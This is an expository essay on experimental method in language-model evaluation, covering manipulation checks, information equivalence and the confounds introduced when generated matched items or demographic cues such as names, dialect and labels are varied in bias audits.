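# Manipulation checks for generated evaluation items meant to vary in one attribute

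## Matched test items and the manipulation check

Researchers often use controlled experiments to test how a language model reacts to some feature of a text, such as a patient's gender or the politeness of a request. They prepare two versions of the text that should differ only in that feature, give both to the model and compare its answers. Other language models now write many of these versions, and they tend to change more than the researchers asked for. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with the insults, films and stories they use to put people into a particular state of mind. They address it with a manipulation check, which measures, separately from the result of the experiment, whether the treatment changed what the experimenter wanted it to change.

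An evaluator might give a model this clinical question: "A 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department with chest tightness and nausea that began two hours ago. He takes medication for high blood pressure. Should he stay overnight for observation?" A second version changes "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she" but is otherwise identical. Each text that an evaluator gives to a model in a test is an item, and two items that should be the same except for one attribute are a matched pair. The attribute the evaluator intends to vary, here gender, is the target attribute. Every other property, such as the text's length or how worried the patient sounds, is an off-target attribute and should stay fixed.

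Suppose the model recommends the overnight stay for the man and sends the woman home. The evaluator concludes that gender changed the answer, because both items went to the same model under the same settings and differ only in three words, which convey the patient's gender and, as far as anyone can see, nothing else. The evaluator needs repeated runs to support this conclusion, because models usually choose their words partly at random and one pair of differing answers may be luck. (A later section compares changed answers on medical questions like this one with the changes that a neutral rewording produces.) But repetition can't show that the three words convey only gender. If the second item also made the patient sound more anxious, a thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of the joint effect of gender and anxiety.

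### Three ways to make a pair

Filling a template gives the tightest control. The evaluator keeps a sentence fixed except for one slot, and puts a different word in that slot for each condition. *IDEAFix* (2026), a framework for testing prompts that should push models away from habitual ideas, uses roughly this method. It takes short creative briefs and varies the adjective attached to each, from traditional through atypical to surprising. GPT-5 proposed positive and negative adjectives for each level but did not rewrite the briefs, and experts in ethics and innovation management chose among the candidates.

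When items are made with a template or a substitution rule, a program can audit them. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) started from 750 human-written sentences and, in some conditions, replaced a single content word with an invented word of the same length and similar spelling patterns. A program then rebuilt every condition from the originals and confirmed that exactly one word of the intended part of speech had changed. The researchers re-derived any items that failed. This kind of audit can prove that an edit changed only one word, but not that it changed the meaning only slightly.

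Many attributes, such as the anger in a complaint or the deference in a request, can't be varied by swapping a pronoun or filling another slot in a template. So the evaluator gives a language model a finished text with an instruction such as "make the patient a woman and keep everything else the same", and the model returns a whole new text. For the clinical question, an invented but unremarkable result might begin: "A 58-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department worried about tightness in her chest, along with some nausea." The patient is now a woman, but she is also worried, and her nausea has been reduced to "some nausea". Either of these extra changes could affect a reader's decision about an overnight stay.

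The loosest method is to generate each version separately, for example by requesting a question from a man with chest pain and then, in a new request, one from a woman. Because the two items aren't based on a shared original text, they may also differ in age, occupation, tone and the order of the symptoms. Evaluators who use this method usually rely on a large sample to average out these differences, which works if the differences are unrelated to the target attribute. If the generator usually writes women's questions in more emotional language, that difference will remain however large the sample is.

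Researchers have fairly good practical reasons to use a generator instead of a template. A generator produces thousands of items in the time a person needs to write a few dozen. Its items also vary, while a template repeats one structure, and a result from one structure may not hold for others. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) lists this kind of narrowness among the threats to a valid test, giving the example of a study of moral reasoning built entirely on trolley problems. Templated text also often reads like a form, whereas real patients ramble. In *Recalibrating the Compass*, Peng and Yang (2025) count generating experimental materials among the new possibilities language models offer communication research, but they also ask how much control the researcher keeps.

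The loss of control matters more with a model than it would with most human readers. Lin uses the term "prompt confounding" for conditions that differ in wording, syntax or length as well as in the intended treatment. In one case Lin reports, a study had found human-like moral preferences in GPT models. Oh and Demberg then reversed many of those preferences by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a change that a human editor would have accepted. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the practical companion to the review, Lin therefore asks for a manipulation check and pretesting for unintended confounds before model-written materials go into an experiment.

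### What the check measures

An experimenter can assign a person to receive an insult but cannot assign anger. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* starts from this gap: psychologists often care about an internal state, can only assign a treatment that should produce it, and use a manipulation check to see how well the treatment did. In a typical anger experiment some participants receive insulting feedback on their work and others receive compliments. Before or after the main task, the experimenter asks everyone how angry they feel. If the insulted group reports no more anger than the other, its later behaviour is poor evidence about the effects of anger, however striking that behaviour was. Leon Festinger had already warned in 1953 that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a manipulation will succeed, as Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) recall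 in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*

The manipulation check must be separate from the main outcome. In the anger experiment, the outcome might be how harshly people punish a stranger, and the check is their anger rating. For the clinical pair, the outcome is the advice about the overnight stay, and the check is whether readers of the second item take the patient to be a woman. It would be circular to conclude that the manipulation worked because the advice changed.

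Attention checks differ from manipulation checks, although psychologists often use the same name for both. In the best-known version, a question about which sports the participant plays follows a long paragraph containing an instruction to ignore the question and click somewhere else. According to Hauser and colleagues, more than 30 percent of participants failed this check in the study that introduced it, and only those who passed responded to the experimental treatment. But a pass shows only that someone read the page. Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021) stress in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* that failing an attention check disqualifies a participant, while passing it doesn't show whether the treatment worked. It is easy to confuse the two checks when testing a language model. If a model can quote a complaint back word for word, it has evidently received the complaint, but this doesn't show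 whether the complaint reads as angry.

Even a proper manipulation check can miss side effects if it tests only the intended change. An insult meant to make people angry should not also make them sad, or at least not sad enough to explain what they do next. VCU News' *An untested foundation?* uses these two emotions to explain what a valid manipulation requires. Fiedler and colleagues therefore distinguish an ordinary check, which tests only the intended change, from a "diagnostic" one, which also rules out side effects on rival causes. For texts, an off-target check covers those side effects by measuring whether the items also vary in attributes that should have stayed fixed.

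### How often psychologists check

Psychologists recommend these practices more often than they follow them. Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal. Researchers had created the vast majority of them for that particular study, without validating them first. Only a minority had been pilot tested or had a manipulation check. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, a later article on one family of manipulations, puts the share with a check at one third. Most of the checks were a single self-report question that looked reasonable on its face, and only a few met the criteria for what Chester and Lasko call "true" validation.

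Roughly two fifths of the manipulations rested on face validity alone, meaning the impression that the treatment ought to work. VCU News reports 42 percent, which fits the 58 percent with some evidence (a pilot study, a check or a citation) in the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* The article on control manipulations has 48 percent instead, so its figure of one third also deserves a little caution. Chester told VCU News that the validity of the unchecked manipulations is unknown, which does not mean it is poor.

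Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 empirical papers published in five psychology journals from January 2015 to February 2016 and found a manipulation check in 204 of them. In 180 of those, the check was verbal and always came at the same point in the procedure, so nobody could tell whether its position affected the results. Fiedler and colleagues coded the 2018 articles in the attitudes section of the journal Chester and Lasko studied. Half of the 143 experiments had a check of some kind, counting attention checks. But across all 175 studies they coded, including correlational ones, 19 percent had a check that tested the intended change, and 5 percent tried to rule out side effects as well. Generated text most needs the check for side effects, so an evaluator who follows ordinary practice in these journals will probably leave out the more important check.

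### The dispute over whether to check at all

Neglect is only part of the explanation, because some psychologists think that checks do harm. Hauser and colleagues describe how this could happen. A participant who has just been insulted and is then given a questionnaire about anger may wonder why the experimenter is asking, notice a feeling that had been vague, or work off some of the anger by filling in the scale. The check then becomes a second treatment, which may strengthen the first, cancel it or interact with it in unplanned ways.

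Experiments support this, including one on anger. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a difficult maths task designed to provoke either anger or shame and recorded their cardiovascular responses. Half the participants reported their emotions along the way and half filled in a control questionnaire. The two groups showed qualitatively different physiological responses in the anger condition but did not differ significantly in the shame condition, which makes it hard to guess in advance when a check will interfere. Other cases that Hauser and colleagues collect point in opposite directions. Sorrow lowered people's ratings of their lives in general, but not when an experimenter first asked how they were feeling. In other experiments, the ease of remembering something swayed a later judgement only when participants had first rated how easy the remembering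 was.

Putting the check after the outcome measure keeps it from affecting the outcome but makes the check less reliable, because people forget what they felt or infer it from what they did. For example, people who have punished someone may conclude that they must have been angry. A researcher can test whether a check interferes by running the experiment with and without it in both the treatment and control groups, which requires four groups instead of two. Hauser and colleagues prefer to move the check into a pilot study, run shortly before the main experiment on people like the eventual participants. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, a 2026 experiment on gender stereotypes in health messages, did this after early trials with built-in checks tired participants. It validated its messages in five separate pilot tests.

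Fiedler and colleagues replied that researchers should replace clumsy checks with better ones. To test whether a shift in one variable produces a shift in another, they argue, researchers need some check that the first shift took place. In practice, the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Fiedler and colleagues recommend unobtrusive measures, such as blind ratings of facial expressions, and accept pilot studies and extra groups that serve only to test the treatment. They also concede that not every experiment needs its own check once a treatment has been shown to work.

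The more serious objection is that a passed check proves little, and a pilot study does not avoid this problem. Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, points out that a treatment should change only the intended construct, while the usual check measures that construct alone. He concludes that checks are at best uninformative and more likely to weaken the test of a hypothesis, and that researchers would do better to assess how specific their manipulations are. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, reach a similar conclusion using an argument that Sigall and Mills made in 1998. A passed check adds nothing if the result has no rival explanation. If there is a rival, the treatment may have changed several things at once, and the experimenter cannot tell from a passed check which of them caused the result.

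A formula that Fiedler and colleagues use for experiments in general makes the point exact. Let D be the finding that the model's advice changed, H the hypothesis that the patient's gender changed it, and H′ the hypothesis that a more anxious wording did. Then

p(H | D) / p(H′ | D) = [p(H) / p(H′)] × [p(D | H) / p(D | H′)]

The left side is the odds of H against H′ after the experiment, and the last ratio is the weight of the evidence. If the rewriter made every female patient sound more anxious, D is about as likely under H′ as under H, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A passed manipulation check, in which raters agree that the patient in the second item is a woman, multiplies the odds by 1 because she is a woman under both hypotheses. A finding that the patients in the two items sound equally anxious would be evidence for H, because it is unlikely if H′ is true.

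Fayant and colleagues also worry that a passed check creates false confidence. They asked 101 researchers at a 2016 conference to review the abstract of an experiment with an obvious rival explanation, and told half of them that the experiment included a successful check. Confidence in the claimed cause averaged 5.12 out of 10 with the check and 4.53 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). In answer to another question, 71 percent of those who saw no check thought that adding one would allow the conclusion, but only 40 percent of those who saw one thought that it did. About 78 percent of the whole sample still called a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment.

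Gruijters seems right about specificity, but "at best uninformative" goes too far for generated text. Sigall and Mills themselves allowed that a check can help when an experiment finds no effect, because it helps show whether the manipulation worked at all. Fayant and colleagues doubt even this, because a check may pick up something that is only correlated with the intended variable. In model evaluation, finding no effect is often reassuring, such as when the model gives the same advice to both patients or does not yield to the pushier request. But if the "pushy" rewrite is barely pushier than the original, the result provides little reassurance, and a failed manipulation check would alert the evaluator to the problem.

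### When the subject is a model

Much of the psychologists' disagreement doesn't apply when the participant is a language model. A model answers from the text in its context, and nothing carries over from one context to the next unless the developer has added some form of memory. An evaluator can ask the model the clinical question in one context, then show it the same item in a new context and ask for the patient's gender or how anxious the patient sounds, without the second question affecting the answer to the first. Hauser and colleagues had to settle for a pilot on people similar to the participants, because someone who has rated the anger in a message can no longer read it as if for the first time. With a model, the evaluator can run the check on the participant itself, as often as they like.

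This only works if the contexts are separate. Lin stresses that earlier replies in a conversation shape later ones, so a check question placed just before the main question can affect the main answer. Developers also update models without announcing it, so a check on one version is weak evidence about a later one. A model's answer to "how anxious does this patient sound?" also doesn't show what influenced its medical advice; Lin cites several studies in which models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour on tasks. For properties of the text, evaluators can use human raters, a program or an LLM judge (a language model that rates or classifies texts) instead of the tested model. They can do this before the experiment, as norming, and use equivalence tests to decide whether a remaining difference is small enough to ignore.

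Changing only the intended attribute is also difficult. Lin describes a cultural-psychology study that prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English. A manipulation check on nationality would presumably have passed, but the study still could not separate the effects of culture and language. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports the same problem in model-simulated users. When researchers change one attribute of such a user and leave another unspecified, choices that depend on the unspecified attribute can shift too. The resulting estimates are sensitive to incidental features of presentation, even when the simulated user correctly reports the attribute it was given.

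A clean edit to the text may not be enough either. Lin describes work by Gui and Toubia in which a model played a shopper and the researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, changing nothing else in the scenario. The model answered as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and simulated demand at first rose with the price. Stating the competitors' prices keeps the model from inferring them, but it then gives those prices more weight than a shopper would. Gui and Toubia restored plausible demand curves by telling the model what the experiment was varying, though a shopper who knows about the experiment may not behave like the one they wanted to simulate.

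## What it means for two texts to differ in one attribute

Whether two texts differ in only one attribute depends on the standard. An evaluator may want them to differ in as few words as possible, to mean the same thing apart from the target attribute, or to leave the reader with the same beliefs about everything else. In Gui and Toubia's experiment, where a model simulated a shopper, raising a price from $5 to $8 also changed the prices the model inferred elsewhere in the shop. That edit changes a single character and meets the first two standards, but it fails the third.

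A program can count changed words, which is the main attraction of that standard. But suppose the clinical question about the man with chest tightness also says "His wife drove him here." If the evaluator changes only the words that refer to the patient, the sentence becomes "Her wife drove her here", and the patient's sexual orientation changes along with her gender. Changing "wife" to "husband" as well keeps the marriage heterosexual but makes the driver a man. Requiring the two texts to have the same meaning doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator still has to choose whether to preserve the patient's sexual orientation or the driver's gender.

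The same-meaning standard allows as much rewording as the attribute needs, so evaluators have to use it for tone or dialect. The same-beliefs standard comes closest to what they want to conclude, but it is the hardest to meet because it depends on the reader as well as the text. A reader who learns that the patient is a woman may also imagine a different job or way of speaking, even if the item mentions neither.

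### Compound treatments

Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that every text edit is a compound treatment, meaning that it changes several things at once. An evaluator can change a variable such as the patient's gender only by changing words, which also differ in frequency, grammar and associations. The item can call the patient a woman, refer to her as "she", give her a first name or include the line "gender: female", and each wording is a different version of the same treatment.

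To credit a changed answer to gender in general, the evaluator has to assume that the version doesn't matter:

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

Here a is the value of the attribute (say, woman), k and k′ are any two wordings that convey it, and Y is the model's answer. The assumption is that the model would give the same advice whichever wording conveyed that the patient was a woman. Researchers in causal inference call this treatment variation irrelevance.

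Outside language too, naming one difference often doesn't fully specify a comparison. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months and others stop sooner, and some supplement breast milk while others don't. The effect of "starting breastfeeding" on a baby's weight at three months therefore depends on what the mothers do after they start.

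Theorists disagree about how to describe the failure. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Judea Pearl defends the rule that links the outcome observed under a treatment to the outcome that assigning the treatment would produce. He regards it as a theorem that needs no amendment, even when versions of a treatment have side effects. The practical lesson for an evaluator is much the same on either view. Yang and colleagues accept that a one-word swap can be a well-defined treatment as a change of words. An evaluator can therefore safely report that replacing "man" with "woman" changed the advice in a certain share of cases, but reporting this as the effect of gender requires a further assumption.

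Yang and colleagues draw three possible responses from the causal-inference literature. Researchers can specify the treatment more narrowly until the remaining versions don't differ in any way that matters. They can try many wordings and show that the effect is stable. Or they can look for conditions under which an average over wordings is still meaningful. Yang and colleagues take this third approach with their paraphrase baseline, which a later section covers.

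### What a reader infers from one detail

Political scientists have studied the same-beliefs standard most closely, because their surveys often describe an imaginary situation and vary one detail. A survey might describe a country that is developing nuclear weapons, call it a democracy in one version and not in the other, and ask whether the respondent would support an attack. Respondents who read "democracy" may also picture a richer country, or an ally. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a formal condition for ruling this out:

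Bᵢ(Zᵢ = 1) = Bᵢ(Zᵢ = 0) for every respondent i

Z is the wording the researcher assigns at random, and B is the respondent's beliefs about the background of the story. Information equivalence is the condition that each respondent would hold the same background beliefs whichever version they read. Random assignment ensures that the wording caused the difference in support for an attack. But researchers can attribute that difference to the belief that the country is a democracy only if the wording worked solely through that belief. Otherwise the measured effect might not even have the same sign as the effect they wanted to measure.

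Dafoe and colleagues expect violations to be common and fairly predictable. They model the respondent as a "realistic Bayesian", someone whose prior beliefs match real-world correlations and who updates them by the rules of probability. When such a person reads the word "democracy", they also update their beliefs about everything that goes with democracy in real countries. The background beliefs that shift should therefore be roughly the same confounders that researchers face when they compare actual countries. Only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments in their review showed any awareness of the problem.

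In July 2015 they tested the idea on 3,080 Americans, using the nuclear weapons story. They asked about support for an attack and about ten features of the country as of ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, changing the description of the regime shifted average beliefs about all ten. Telling respondents to treat the situation as a general one did little to reduce these differences. Stating the country's military strength, trade and alliances reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but left large differences in beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

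In the most successful version, the country's regime depended on chance. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one text the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president survives and so does the democracy. Readers can infer little about the country's religion or oil reserves from whether the shot was fatal. Dafoe and colleagues call this an embedded natural experiment. Readers of the two texts differed much less in most of their background beliefs than readers in the other versions did, including beliefs about facts that the more detailed story had stated outright.

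This design has drawbacks. Respondents thought the story much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe, so the result may not apply to a country like Belgium. A president who has survived a shooting may also win sympathy. To check whether sympathy affected the result, the researchers wrote a story in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and got a similar estimate. In another experiment, they had a firm allocate childcare places by lottery, but some differences in background beliefs remained. Winners may have inferred that the firm offered many places, and losers that it offered few.

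All three versions of the nuclear weapons story led to the same broad conclusion, that Americans are less willing to attack a democracy, although the estimate was slightly larger in the assassination version. So a violation of information equivalence is a reason to doubt a result, but the result may still be right.

Under this condition, the evaluator must also decide which beliefs count as background. A model might recommend different tests for a woman because heart disease can present differently in women, which is arguably part of the attribute, or because it inferred that she is more anxious, which is not.

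### When the respondent is simulated

A survey respondent has an income and shopping habits before the survey begins, and random assignment balances these across versions even if nobody measures them. A simulated respondent has no income or shopping habits until the prompt or the model supplies them, so changing the treatment can also change the simulated person and their surroundings, as Gui and Toubia (2023) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*.

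One study set the prices of 40 supermarket products at eleven levels, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the current price was higher, the model's answers gave higher past and competing prices and more time before the product expired. These guesses are sensible for someone who sees a price in a shop, but they are a problem for an experimenter who wants to change only that price. Among about 1,000 Americans who answered the same purchase questions, demand fell steadily as prices rose, whereas the model's simulated demand rose and then fell.

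Stating the missing details helped only up to a point. When the prompt fixed the price of a rival drink at $8.26, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and otherwise refused, a far sharper cutoff than real shoppers would show. Using another set of human answers, Gui and Toubia added personal characteristics step by step. With 14 demographic facts, the simulated purchase probabilities differed from the human ones by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but with 30 characteristics it rose again to 0.193. They suspect the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

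Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $8. Do you buy it?" could refer to a price that the shopper happens to find or one that an experimenter has set regardless of everything else. In the notation of causal inference, the answer is P(Y | D) under the first reading and P(Y | do(D)) under the second, where Y is the purchase, D is the price and "do" marks an intervention. These answers differ, so no model can give both correctly from the same prompt.

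Their remedy is to reveal the design in the prompt by telling the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by amounts ranging from 1 percent to more than 60 percent. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still far from human behaviour. After training on human answers, the error was 0.134 when both training and test prompts hid the design and 0.113 when both revealed it.

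The comparison on untrained models has the kind of flaw it is meant to fix, because its two prompts differ in more than whether they reveal the design. The prompt that hid the design gave the model the role of a customer, while the prompt that revealed it gave the model the role of an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain may come from the change of role.

Revealing the design also gives up the benefits of hiding it. Experimenters hide it from people in a study so that participants don't act as they think the experimenter wants, and so that the situation resembles ordinary life. A researcher who only wants to predict what shoppers will do can perhaps do without these benefits, but losing them is serious for someone testing how a model treats patients. If the prompt includes the fact that researchers randomised the patient's gender, the model can easily infer what is being tested,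 and the prompt no longer resembles a real patient's question.

### A name, an age and a dialect

Changing only a first name can change several beliefs about a person. Dafoe and colleagues extended a study of attitudes to welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. The original researchers had included a rating of the applicant as a worker, hoping to rule out assumptions about work ethic and leave only racial hostility as an explanation. In the extension, the rating reduced the differences in most of the measured beliefs, but the name still affected whether respondents thought the applicant had grown up poor or would soon have another child. An embedded natural experiment is hardly possible here, because it isn't believable that a lottery would assign someone's race. It also isn't clear that the evaluator should remove every difference in beliefs about class, since some would say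 that these associations are part of how race works in the United States.

Changing an age can be just as small an edit. Zhang and Ma (2026) point out in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that describing a simulated person as 65 may also imply retirement, poorer health and a different income. They call this a composite intervention. Changing the age can also make the rest of a story implausible. The patient in the clinical question is 58 and takes medication for high blood pressure, which is unremarkable. If the evaluator changes 58 to 18, the medication needs an explanation, such as kidney disease, and a doctor would interpret the chest tightness with that in mind. Deleting the medication makes the story plausible again but also makes the patient healthier, and adding an explanation introduces another illness. The evaluator therefore cannot keep both the rest of the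 wording and the impression of an otherwise ordinary patient.

Dafoe and colleagues describe a general limit of this sort, the plausibility constraint. The more background details a researcher fixes, the more likely it is that no real case fits them all. Fixing one detail can even make readers' beliefs about another shift more when the attribute changes. If the nuclear weapons story is set in the Middle East, readers can infer more about the country's religion from the word "democracy" than they could if it were set elsewhere, because democracy and religion are more closely related there.

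Dialect is harder still, because it can affect the wording of the whole request. In one pair of medical questions, "I have been bruising easily for 12 hours" becomes "I been bruizin' easy for 12 hours" in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak. The symptom and its duration are the same, but the reader may form different ideas about the writer's region, education and formality as well as their race. An evaluator who insisted on changing as few words as possible would rarely test dialect, even though people do write to chatbots in dialect.

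### Four ways to signal the same group

The bruising example comes from *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of treatment variation irrelevance for demographic cues. The researchers signalled the same groups in four ways and checked whether the conclusions agreed. They built 14.8 million prompts from 501 first-person requests for advice. In the healthcare prompts, the user describes a symptom and asks whether to seek care; in the salary prompts, they ask what starting pay to request; and in the legal prompts, they ask whether someone has treated them unlawfully. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered with yes or no, or with a single dollar figure. The researchers chose and wrote the prompts so that the right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender.

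The first cue was a first name in a short note of the kind a chatbot keeps about its user. The names came from three published lists, with 50 names from each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The second cue was dialect, which was used only to indicate race. The third was an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group, taken from one of two datasets. The fourth was an explicit label in the same kind of note, such as one describing the user as a Black male.

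GPT-5 nano translated the requests into dialect. A native speaker reviewed all 546 translated components for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped additions, and corrected two. A program confirmed that the translations kept every number and barely changed the length. So the dialect items did well on the same-meaning standard, at least in one reviewer's judgment.

To compare cues, the researchers measured how far each one shifted a model's answer to each prompt relative to its answer with no cue. They then correlated the shifts across prompts. Cues of the same type agreed very closely, with an average correlation of about 0.99 between name lists and 0.92 between the two sets of conversations. Names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84. Conversations correlated with the other types at about 0.7, and dialect at only about 0.49.

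Dialect's low figure may be partly noise, because each request had only one dialect version, while the researchers could average over 100 Black names from each list. But the conversations had as many versions as the names and still agreed much less with other cues than with each other. The models' answers depended more on the type of cue than on the race it conveyed. Shifts correlated at about 0.98 when the same type of cue was used for Black and White users, but at 0.66 when different cues were used for the same group.

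In a repeated run, for example, GPT-5.2 answered yes to between 72 and 92 percent of healthcare prompts, depending on the cue condition, and its average salary recommendation ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600. These ranges include the condition without a cue. For any one cue, however, its average salary recommendation for Black users was within 2 percent of its average for White users.

### When the cue changes the verdict

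A bias audit is meant to show which group does better. For each of nine combinations of task and model, the researchers calculated the ratio of outcomes for Black and White users with each cue. They counted a reversal when two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. They found at least one reversal in 8 of the 9 combinations for race, and in 8 of 9 for the equivalent comparison of women and men.

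Reversals can be tiny in samples this large. For gender in the healthcare cell with GPT-5.2, the ratios ranged from 0.985 to 1.001, a spread few people would care about. Others are larger, such as the one for legal advice from the same model, where the Black–White ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the cue.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that an audit with only one cue would disagree with the majority of cues in its cell 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. They describe this as getting the direction of the difference wrong, which is a little too strong, because they also count a cue that shows no difference when most others show one. Dialect disagreed with the majority in 6 of 9 cells and conversations in 5, whereas names rarely did. But three of the seven or eight cues in a cell are name lists, so names help form the majority they are compared with.

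Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the dialect condition. The other cues compare a Black-marked prompt with a White-marked one, but the dialect condition compares a Black-marked prompt with the original request in standard English, which doesn't mark the writer as White. A matching White dialect would also have signalled region or class. The comparison is easier to defend for Llama and OLMo, which labelled the writers of nearly all unmarked prompts as White, than for GPT-5.2, which usually answered "unknown". The gender result doesn't have this problem because it involved no dialect, and it still showed reversals in 8 of 9 cells.

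### What else the cues carried

Part of the explanation is that most of the cues barely signalled the user's race to the models. The researchers showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the share of Black-cued prompts for which each model classified the user as Black, along with the prompts' length and reading grade. The reading grade is the Flesch–Kincaid score, which estimates from sentence and word length how many years of schooling a text requires. Prompts without a cue averaged 42 words and a reading grade of about 6.

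| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 | Change in reading grade | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | +1.6 | 49 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | −0.7 | 42 |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 | 48 |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 | 182–288 |

By this measure, the conversations would fail a manipulation check for race. They also made the prompts several times longer, much more positive in tone and harder to read. Across all prompts, the type of cue explained 45 percent of the variation in reading grade level.

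In a statistical model of the answers, reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine cells, and the race that the model inferred was significant in seven. In those seven, inferred race had a larger coefficient than the race the cue was supposed to convey. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, inferring that the user was Black rather than White was associated with a recommendation about $1,240 higher, and each additional reading grade with one about $250 lower. With millions of prompts, even small effects can easily reach significance, and Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that these variables explain little of the overall variation. A model's answer to a direct question about the user's race may also differ from what shaped its advice.

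OLMo's results are the clearest sign that a cue can change answers without conveying the attribute. OLMo never classified a dialect prompt as coming from a Black user, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of either other model, lowering its average salary recommendation by about 8 percent. An evaluator who saw only the salaries would probably report racial bias. Users who write in this dialect would get worse advice, but apparently because of their wording, not because the model had identified their race.

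Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using six cues, seven models and four writing and advice tasks. Results agreed well across cues overall but differed enough to change findings about bias.

### A purer cue or a result for each cue

One response to these findings is to look for a cue that conveys race and little else. On this view, race has an effect to measure, but names, dialects and conversations measure it badly because they convey so much other information. The explicit label is then the best of the four cues. It adds about seven words, leaves the request unchanged and, in two of the three models, almost always conveys the intended race. Where a name also suggests class, the evaluator can state the person's job and income. This approach suits the question of whether a model would treat two people differently if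 they were alike in every respect but race.

Stating race explicitly is unrealistic because few people begin a medical question that way. Weeber and colleagues warn particularly against relying on cues that are overly explicit and rare in real use. Adding details to make a cue purer creates other problems, as the Coca-Cola prices and the 18-year-old patient show. Agreement between similar cues also doesn't prove that they are pure. The three name lists had few names in common and gave almost identical results, but the results would agree just as well if the Black-sounding names on all three suggested a lower social class.

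Tonneau and colleagues argue instead that there is no cue-free effect to find. A language model responds to words, so what looks like an effect of race is a response to particular names, grammatical forms or habits of conversation. They therefore recommend testing several cues that people actually use, auditing what else each one signals, and reporting the result for each cue along with the range. Pooling the results would hide differences between cues. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, ratios of 0.959 and 1.024 would average close to 1, although some Black users would hear "yes" less often than White users and others more often.

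The difficulty with that advice is that the cues closest to real use are also the hardest to interpret. A label varies little besides the category, while a name adds class, a conversation adds topic, length and mood, and a dialect changes the request itself. Reporting a separate result for dialect tells the evaluator that dialect matters but not which part of it does. It also leaves open how much of the difference any rewording would have caused. (Unplanned differences of this kind also turn up in generated items, as a later section's audit of a discrimination dataset shows.)

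For most audits of deployed systems, reporting results separately for each cue still seems the better default, because the people affected write whole messages and get worse advice whichever feature of the message is responsible. If the question is how a model treats people who write in African American Vernacular English, the grammar, register and regional associations are all part of the treatment, and removing them would change the question. To claim that the model discriminates by race as such, the evaluator needs a cue that conveys race and little else, and has to show that it does.

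## Testing that the intended attribute moved and the others did not

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, use a procedure called norming to show that two sets of items differ in one attribute and match in the rest. Before the experiment, a separate group of people rates candidate items, and the researchers use the ratings to match items across conditions or drop those that don't fit. The raters might judge how plausible a sentence is or how pleasant its subject sounds (its valence). For word frequency, researchers usually use counts from large collections of text.

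A student exercise from Saarland University is a small example of this routine. People answer questions such as "How likely is it for a doctor to cure someone?" on a seven-point scale, then answer the same question about a patient. Their ratings are a manipulation check on plausibility. The exercise then addresses word frequency, since a rare noun might slow readers down whether or not it suits the verb.

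Matching sets of items is laborious when several attributes matter. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, describe a study of gender stereotypes that needed one set of household chores for a male character and another for a female character. The sets had to match in how gendered, pleasant, difficult and time-consuming the chores were. Researchers long did this by hand, swapping items until the averages matched, but several programs can now do it.

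The list of attributes also keeps growing. Cutler (1981), in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, worried that researchers kept finding new properties of words that affect results and had to match each one. Her subtitle asked whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments in 1990. The experiments continued, mainly because researchers controlled a few variables and ignored the others.

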